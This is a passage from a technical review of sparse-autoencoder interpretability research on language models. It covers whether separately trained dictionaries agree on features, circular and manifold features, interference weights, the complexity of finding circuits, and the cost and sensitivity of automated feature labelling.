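To investigate these combinations, the team trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one dictionary instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of the rugby direction included sports, words that start with R and references to Ireland. Given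 only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

These decompositions show that the directions of many latents can be broken into smaller parts. They are weaker evidence about how GPT-2 works, because the team didn't test whether the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE also left 45 per cent of the variance in the directions unexplained, and some of that variance could be specific to Einstein or rugby.

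### Changing only the random seed

A unique list of features should not depend on an autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

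In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42 per cent of latents were shared. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. Even when nine Pythia dictionaries were compared, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One clearly represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but any single dictionary evidently lacks many interpretable latents that another run would find.

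Larger dictionaries agreed less with one another, whereas one would expect them to agree more if they were converging on the true list. However, agreement rose with longer training, so some of this disagreement may come from too little training. Agreement also depended on the autoencoders' design, and was higher for those with the original L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 3,072 latents with a looser matching rule, 94 per cent of latents had a match. The figure of 30 per cent therefore applies to one set-up, and others can give very different results.

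Dictionaries can also disagree about individual directions while agreeing about the space those directions cover, as two maps of a town can have grids at different angles. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that failed to recur had weak individual effects but were concentrated in small subspaces that did recur. They reproduced this with synthetic data in which the true features filled a known subspace. Autoencoders found the subspace every time but divided it into different latents. In such a case, the list of latents is partly arbitrary even though the information it describes is not.

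The model could still have a correct list. The synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues had one by construction, and most autoencoders still missed nearly all of it. Researchers see only the activation vector $h$, and different sets of directions can reconstruct it equally well, as the six and nine latents for coloured shapes do. Researchers can identify the true directions only if some further assumption rules out the alternatives.

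Mathematicians have proved that the true directions are identifiable under some assumptions about the data or about which inputs a researcher can try. But according to Shi and colleagues' summary, Cui and colleagues found that, in the cases they studied, even an ideally trained autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. To apply any of these results to a language model, researchers would need to show that its features meet the assumptions, and nobody has a way to check this without knowing the features.

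### Days of the week on a circle

A feature may also need more than one direction to describe it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates separates it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because a model could store them as two independent numbers.

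To find irreducible features, the team grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and plots for other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

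If Monday is day 0, the positions around such a circle are

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, moving two days forward means turning by about 103 degrees, and Sunday is followed by Monday. Neither of the circle's two coordinates means much by itself. "Day of the week" could count as one feature, as two dimensions or as seven separate days, and the total number of features depends on that choice.

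The team tested the circles on questions that require counting forward from a day or month. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation vector. This is good evidence that the circle carries information the models need, but not that they calculate the answer by moving around it. The evidence for the GPT-2 circles is weaker. Shi and colleagues note that GPT-2 small answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and that the team did not run causal tests on that model's circles. They also cite Prieto and colleagues, who found a similar circle when a network compressed twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so a circle does not prove that the underlying feature is two-dimensional.

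Other features lie on curved surfaces, which researchers call manifolds. One Anthropic report describes a model that represents the number of characters as a position on a curve, which a sparse autoencoder splits into many separate latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B used far more latents for such a manifold than it has dimensions. To represent years, most dictionaries used some latents for decades and others for the last digit. Someone who reads the label of one such latent learns about a small region of the manifold and may not notice the rest.

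### How a manifold can use up latents

Manifolds could make the number of latents a very poor guide to the number of features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the aim is to minimise

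$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on that feature. For a feature that is simply on or off, one latent removes most of the loss and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features. This fits the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet.

When the team trained autoencoders on points around a circle, however, extra latents kept lowering the loss, because each could cover a shorter arc. The loss stopped falling only after dozens of latents. An autoencoder can therefore use extra latents to divide a common manifold more finely instead of representing a rarer feature.

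Whether an extra latent lowers the loss more on a manifold or on a new, rarer feature depends on two rates. The team assumes that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The larger $\alpha$ is, the faster features become rare further down the list, and the smaller $\beta$ is, the longer a manifold keeps benefiting from extra latents. The problem arises when $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, because the benefit of one more latent on a manifold then shrinks more slowly than the benefit of moving on to the next rarer feature.

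If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

When $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents represents about ten times as many features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it represents only about 5.4 times as many. Even one manifold can cause this kind of shortfall. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

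Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real dictionaries, because nobody knows the true frequencies of a model's features or the shapes of its manifolds. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, $\alpha$ is zero and the problem does not arise, but the frequencies of names in text may be a poor guide to those of features in a model. The shape of the manifolds could also prevent the problem. Extra latents soon stopped helping when the team used artificial manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the centre. The points on GPT-2's circles for days and months vary in this way, which is a small reason for optimism.

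### Dictionaries of random networks

If good latents show that a dictionary has found a model's features, a model that has learned nothing should not produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and training autoencoders on the resulting activations. To rate the latents, a language model described each one and then used the description to predict where the latent was active.

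In many settings, latents from the random models scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. This is probably because text is full of rare, recognisable items such as individual words, and a random network preserves many of the differences between them. When the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

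Trained and random models still differed in a way the scores did not measure. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. The gap in scores was also larger for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that a shuffled one-layer model gave mostly single-token latents.

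Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed every latent's direction at its random starting value. In another, they fixed the encoder. In a third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, the best of these versions came close to full training:

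| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test tries, for instance, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

These dictionaries were only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 per cent of a direction's squared length free to change, and the team trained all the other parts as usual. With completely fixed directions or a fixed encoder, explained variance fell to about 0.6, and changing facts worked less well. Shi and colleagues also report that, in tests on the indirect-object circuit, a dictionary with fixed random directions was much worse than trained ones at controlling the model's answer. The chess dictionaries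 also showed a large gap between trained and untrained transformers.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. But if very different dictionaries get nearly the same scores, researchers cannot use those scores to decide which dictionary has the correct list of features.

### Replies

One reply is that autoencoders learn different features because researchers train them badly. Brzozowski and Chung tied each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which made separately trained dictionaries more similar. In ordinary dictionaries, latents whose encoder weights and decoder directions were more closely aligned were more likely to recur, with a correlation of 0.65. Gerasimov and colleagues also got more stable dictionaries by pooling distinct latents from several runs, without losing explained variance.

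Better agreement between runs is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the latents are correct. If absorption lowers the training loss, every run may absorb the same features in the same way. Agreement can also come from the set-up. Shi and colleagues describe the archetypal autoencoder, a design whose reported stability came from giving every run the same starting point.

Matryoshka dictionaries address absorption more directly, but the researcher decides in advance where the nested parts begin and end, so the resulting hierarchy partly reflects that choice. Newer proposals change the units. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with small subspaces, which may suit circular features better.

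Another reply is that features do split, but that this is not a problem. Concepts form hierarchies. For example, a greyhound is a dog, and a dog is an animal. A model could represent all three levels, and dictionaries of different sizes could each describe one of them correctly. Paulo and Belrose favour a view like this, in which people divide the activation space into useful categories and then divide those categories further. On this view, there can be a correct list of features at each level of detail, but the total number of features depends on which level someone chooses.

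This is probably right about San Francisco and the letter L, but it does not cover every case, because the two round clusters had no hierarchy. Concepts also do not fit into a single tree. The parts of the rugby latent belong to one hierarchy of sports and another of spelling, and a list organised by one would split up groups in the other.

A dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A researcher who finds a direction that makes a model report false errors in computer code has learned something about that model, even if another dictionary splits the direction into three. Circuits built from latents also depend on the choice of dictionary, and may be ambiguous in other ways. Claims that a model lacks a feature are harder to defend, because a dictionary trained with a different seed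 or size might have had a latent for it.

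## Can the circuits be enumerated as well?

A complete list of a model's features would leave out how the model computes them, just as a list of a program's variables leaves out the code. Someone who knew that Haiku has latents for Dallas, for Texas and for "say Austin" still wouldn't know that the Dallas latents activate the Texas latents, or that a shortcut bypasses the Texas latents.

A latent's label also gives little information about what the latent does, because it usually summarises only the text that activates the latent. Liu and Deng (2026) instead read each latent's role from the weights in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. Multiplying a latent's direction by the unembedding matrix gives the output tokens it promotes, and multiplying it by the next layer's query and key matrices shows how it affects attention.

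Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "Freezer", though this share depends on thresholds they chose. But in 88 to 100 per cent of their tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, switching off such a latent changed the score of the expected token more than switching off a comparable latent did. To find out what the remaining latents do, researchers probably have to trace their effects on attention and on later latents.

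### Counting the connections

A dictionary of $n$ latents has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million latents, which gives about $9 \times 10^{14}$ pairs. Checking one pair per second would take about 28 million years. On the same token, a latent can directly affect only latents in later layers, so at most half of these pairs can be direct same-token connections.

Attention adds many more, because attention scores depend on pairs of latents and every head has its own coefficient for each pair. A model with 30 million latents and only 144 heads, as in GPT-2 small, would have up to $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ coefficients. Some steps may also need several latents at once, and 30 million latents can form $4.5 \times 10^{21}$ groups of three.

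These figures count possible connections, and a model may use only a tiny fraction of them. A computer also doesn't need to store them all, because it can calculate any of them from the two latents' directions and the model's weights. The hard part is finding and understanding the connections that matter.

### One prompt or every input

An attribution graph is much smaller because it includes only the latents active on one prompt. With 235 active latents per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 active latents and about 5.5 million ordered pairs before pruning.

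Such a graph is a local description, covering only the input researchers built it for, whereas a global description holds for every input. The Dallas graph doesn't show whether Haiku uses the same connections to name the capital of the state containing Houston, and researchers can't build a graph for every possible prompt. Local graphs are also hard to merge. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve.

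Virtual weights are a natural starting point for a global description. If an earlier latent $s$ writes the direction $d_s$ to the residual stream, and a later latent $t$ reads the stream with encoder weights $e_t$, the virtual weight between them is

$$v_{s \to t} = e_t^{\top} d_s$$

This number is the same for every input, unlike the weight of an edge in an attribution graph. In a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of the directions that $s$ writes to the residual stream before $t$ reads from it.

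But millions of latents share a few thousand dimensions, so nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. Suppose a Texas latent writes the direction $(1, 0)$ and a latent for Arabic script reads the direction $(0.5, 0.87)$. Their virtual weight is 0.5, which looks like a real connection. If the two latents are never active in the same place, this weight may have no effect on the model's behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

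Anthropic had seen signs of interference weights in larger models. Turner and colleagues recall that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined latents that were never active together over millions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 latents in their 18-layer research model on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together.

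This is only suggestive, because 150 million tokens is a small sample for pairs. The 18-layer model's largest transcoder has 88 active latents per token out of 10 million. If latents were equally common and independent, a given pair would be active together about once in 13 billion tokens. Some of the unused connections may therefore matter on rare text.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by giving more weight to latents that occur together:

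$$v_{s \to t} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}$$

For a latent that predicts the names of games, this ranking put many more interpretable connections at the top. But it misses inhibition. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives zero even though the connection matters.

### Measuring every weight in a one-layer model

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues studied interference in a transformer small enough that they could measure the interference's effects directly. The model has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors, and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. There were 331 million of them, over a hundred times the number of parameters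 in the model.

They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with value $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. Suppose the source has the value 1 on one token in a hundred and is otherwise zero. If $w$ is 2 and $p_j$ is 0.2 whenever the source is active, the effectiveness is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.01 \times 0.16 = 0.0032$. If $w$ is 3 but $p_j$ is only 0.0001, the effectiveness is 0.0000045. The larger weight is about 700 times less effective because it promotes a token that the model considers very unlikely anyway.

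Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight. It is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse.

The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows why the size of a weight can mislead. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only do harm. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the team ranked the weights by effectiveness, the one promoting "T" came first and the one promoting "E" second, and both tokens are plausible continuations.

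The team then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Share removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model's normal loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens, so removing 85 per cent of the weights undoes only about 1.4 per cent of the improvement from training. When the team kept only 1 per cent of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance was much worse.

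Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation, so the team did it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6 per cent of them helped the model, but the most helpful 2.43 per cent of the sample accounted for 90 per cent of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6 per cent accounted for 99 per cent. In the full model, 2.43 per cent would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters.

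Most connections can be removed with little effect, which is encouraging about interference, but the description that remains is discouragingly long. Even this tiny model needs millions of connections, and probably tens of millions for a close match. The share of connections that matter may be very different in a large model, but if only one in a million of the $9 \times 10^{14}$ pairs of latents for Haiku mattered, that would still be 900 million connections.

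Turner and colleagues suspect that the units are the main problem, and that a better score for the weights would not help much. The same computation can need many connections in one set of units and few in another. For example, a rule about which parts of speech follow one another takes very many connections if its units are individual tokens.

### Circuits that are hard to find

Finding the circuit for one behaviour can be hard even in a network small enough for researchers to list every connection. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for feed-forward networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. A network with 100 neurons has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ sets of 20 neurons, far too many to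 test one by one.

Many of the problems they studied are NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A few are tractable:

| Problem | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size for one input | Intractable (NP-complete) |
| Find one that works for every input | Intractable, and probably harder still |
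| Count the sufficient circuits of limited size for one input | Intractable (#P-complete) |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | Intractable (NP-complete) |
| Find neurons that respond to every input in one set and none in another | Tractable |
| Find a sufficient circuit for one input, with one neuron it can't do without | Tractable |

Even for one input, no efficient method can count the sufficient circuits in every network, let alone list them.

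Global circuits are harder to find than local ones because they are harder to check. A researcher can test a proposed circuit on one input by running the circuit and the network and comparing their outputs, but testing it on every input may require considering exponentially many cases. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that finding a sufficient circuit remains hard in shallow networks, and that the smallest one is hard even to approximate.

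The last problem in the table is easy because the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest one. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the last removal form a sufficient circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. In a network with 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 removals, but the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes one component at a time, is well suited to this easier problem and unlikely to solve the harder ones.

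Worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyze, but those networks may be very different from trained ones. Training is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a proof by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. Researchers nevertheless train networks with billions of parameters, partly because they don't need the best possible weights.

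Trained networks could also have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that don't match the model's behaviour. They are more hopeful about converting some local problems into satisfiability problems (finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions), because software for solving these often works well in practice.

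### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search can also succeed and still leave open which circuit is the right one. Consider a small network that decides whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. It has three neurons:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The network answers yes if $a + b - c$ is greater than one half. Two separate circuits give the right answer on every input:

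| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Circuit 1: $a$ | Circuit 2: $b - c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The circuits share no neurons and use different methods. Neuron $a$ adds the inputs and checks whether the total exceeds 1, while $b$ and $c$ copy the first input and cancel it if the second is missing. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, and neither contains an unnecessary neuron.

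The completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed would reject both circuits, because each leaves out the other, which can do the same job. Only the set of all three neurons passes. Stricter tests can rule out some alternatives, but they favour larger circuits and take much more work. A complete test of the 26-head circuit for indirect objects would have to check 67 million subsets.

Trained networks can have the same ambiguity. In experiments on small networks, researchers found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal computation under intervention, and a single algorithm could match it in several parts of the activation space. For large language models, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can get different circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they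 do the analysis, and describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

The choice of circuit may not matter for predicting the output, but it matters for removing a behaviour, because disabling one circuit may leave another that produces the same behaviour.

### Shorter descriptions

A description of a model doesn't need a separate entry for every connection if many follow the same pattern. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 differ mainly in their orientation, so one diagram and a list of angles could describe much of the family. Induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated sequences) work in much the same way whether the sequence contains the name "Sally" or a name the model has never seen.

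Arithmetic is a promising example. Ameisen and colleagues studied the 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. In their 18-layer model, 2,931 latents were prominent on these problems, which gives about 8.6 million ordered pairs. Within this narrow domain, most of the virtual weights between latents made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated latents for sums ending in 5, so a table of final digits can summarise many connections. Other latents tracked the approximate size of the answer.

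Even here, the team made mistakes when they labelled latents from text examples alone. They thought a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was for sums ending in 5, and found the mistake only when they plotted its activity on all 10,000 problems. In most domains, researchers can't list all the inputs to check a label this way.

Grouping latents could shorten the list much further. If 30 million latents fell into 30,000 groups of 1,000, there would be 900 million ordered pairs of groups, a million times fewer than the ordered pairs of latents. But Ameisen and colleagues grouped latents by hand according to their role on a particular prompt, and two latents that belong together on one prompt may do different things on another. They also tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

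Sparsity also helps, because a direct connection has no effect while its source is inactive. The 235 latents active on a typical token in Haiku form about 27,500 unordered pairs. The 16 billion tokens used to train Haiku's largest transcoder would therefore contain as many as $4.4 \times 10^{14}$ occurrences of a pair, but text is repetitive, so the number of different pairs should be far smaller. A list of the pairs that occur together would still omit most inhibitory connections and all those that matter only on unfamiliar text.

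The acceptable amount of compression depends on the description's purpose. Because of absorption, a latent for words that start with S has an exception for "short", which a rule about the group would probably leave out. That omission is fine when describing how a model usually spells, but proving that a model never behaves in a certain way requires finding every exception that could matter.

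## Can a list of millions of features be described and checked?

A rule about a group of latents, like a label on an attribution graph, is only as good as the descriptions of the latents in it. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million latents. Describing them by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 1,250 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions and do most of the checking.

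### From active passages to a scored description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, released open-source software for this. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model and its dictionary on a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
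3. Give the description to a scoring model along with other passages, and measure how well it can predict the latent's activity.

There are several ways to do the third step. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, it only decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. Fuzzing is similar, but the scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the detection score is

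$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected})$$

so guessing gives 0.5.

A description can fit a latent's strong activations but not its weak ones. When the describing model was given only the strongest examples for one latent, it described the latent as representing a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When it was given examples of every strength, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television heroine "Buffy". The narrow description had a detection score of 0.74 and the broader one 0.93. If the scoring model correctly rejected every inactive passage, a score of 0.74 would mean that it identified only 48 of 100 active ones.

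Showing examples of every strength gives better descriptions on average, but it can make some worse. For a latent that responds to food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a clear description that scored 0.89, while the mixed examples led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

### From GPT-2's neurons to agents

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this approach to the neurons of GPT-2 XL in May 2023. GPT-4 wrote 307,200 descriptions, and over 1,000 of them had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

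Even these descriptions were often wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700 of them and tested 300 on new sentences. On average, only 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only half of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday".

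The simulation scores missed these errors because they used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5 per cent.

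Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, with the active ones spread evenly over the range of activation strengths. For about 500 latents from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the median detection score was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.63. A stronger describing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not do much better than Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as a person. The describing model's skill was therefore probably not the main limit.

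Newer systems run experiments instead of relying on a fixed set of examples. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that starts with four candidate descriptions of a latent, writes sentences to test each one, measures the latent's activity, and then accepts, rejects or revises the description. One latent in Qwen3-4B had the published label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The latent turned out to be inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the agent narrowed the description to "can't". In one layer of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the score measuring whether sentences written from a description activate the latent rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The comparison used only ten latents per layer, and the descriptions improved much less at predicting activity on existing text.

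*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added near misses, which are passages close to the description that should leave the latent inactive. Its agent scored 91.4 per cent on a measure that combines activation on matching passages with inactivity on near misses, compared with 78.3 per cent for SAGE. The agent revises each description for up to ten rounds and keeps the version that does best on the same kind of scores that the paper reports, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

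It may also be possible to describe a latent without the passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a latent from its direction alone. Its descriptions agreed with the published ones for 52 per cent of 1,000 unfamiliar latents in an early layer of Gemma 3 27B, but for only 27 per cent in a late layer. The published descriptions also came from a language model, so agreement does not prove that either description is correct.

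### The cost of labelling

Paulo and colleagues published prices for Llama 3.1 70B, which give the following totals for a dictionary as large as Haiku's. The last row assumes the same price per token for Liu and colleagues' agent, which uses about 760,000 tokens per latent.

| Task | One million latents | 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Write descriptions | $200 | $6,000 |
| Score by detection | $5,900 | $176,000 |
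| Score by fuzzing | $6,800 | $203,000 |
| Score by simulation (cheaper version) | $36,000 | $1.1 million |
| Describe and test with an agent | $260,000 | $7.8 million |

Checking a description therefore costs about 30 times as much as writing it, even with the cheapest method in the table. Actual costs vary a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents with the same pipeline, including $45 on scoring. At that rate, a million latents would cost about $93,000. These sums are still small compared with the cost of training a large model.

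Rare latents are a bigger obstacle than money. If a latent is active on one token in a billion, finding 40 examples means searching about 40 billion tokens of text. Liu and colleagues' agent can instead insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and check which tokens activate the latent. This needs far less text, but it will miss a latent that activates only on a long passage.

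### Specificity and sensitivity

A label such as "harmful requests" makes two claims. Specificity is the share of the latent's activations on which the concept is present, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent is active:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$$

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages, 950 of which contain harmful requests, and the whole collection has 5,000 passages with such requests. Its specificity is 95 per cent and its sensitivity is 19 per cent. Someone who read only the active passages would think the latent was an excellent detector, because they wouldn't see the 4,050 passages it missed.

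Specificity is easier to measure because software can find every passage on which the latent is active, but the latent's activity doesn't show which passages it missed. If a concept occurs in one passage in 100,000, finding 100 examples requires examining about 10 million passages. Detection scores don't help find missed passages, because randomly chosen inactive passages will hardly ever contain the concept. A language model can write new examples from the description, but if they don't activate the latent, the description may be too broad, as it was for "n't".

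Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the description. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent was active, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the latent. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for real examples, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

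Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. Absorption probably explains some of the failures. Tian and colleagues also could not test 79 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionaries, because these latents were too rare or needed longer passages.

Rare latents may well do worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased passages and checked whether the same latents stayed active in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.59 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones as the dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and more latents were active per token. The number of active latents mattered much more than dictionary size. When TopK keeps more latents, some are only just above the cutoff, and a small change in wording can push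 them below it.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in dictionaries that had more active latents. Their tests were designed differently and did not single out rare latents, so both results could be right. Losing a latent is not always a fault either, because a paraphrase may remove the word that the latent represents. The "rare" latents in the GPT-2 experiment were active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of tokens, making them thousands of times more common than the rarest concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries.

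### Descriptions that fail on other text

A description can also hold on one collection of text and fail on another, which researchers call an interpretability illusion. Suppose a latent responds to numbers followed by a unit. In a collection of recipes, its strongest examples would all be amounts of flour and sugar, so the description "ingredient quantities" would score very well. Testing it on more recipes would not reveal the mistake, but testing it on engineering reports would, because the latent would also be active on lengths and voltages. OpenAI warned of this problem in 2023, since its descriptions only summarise a correlation in the text given to GPT-4.

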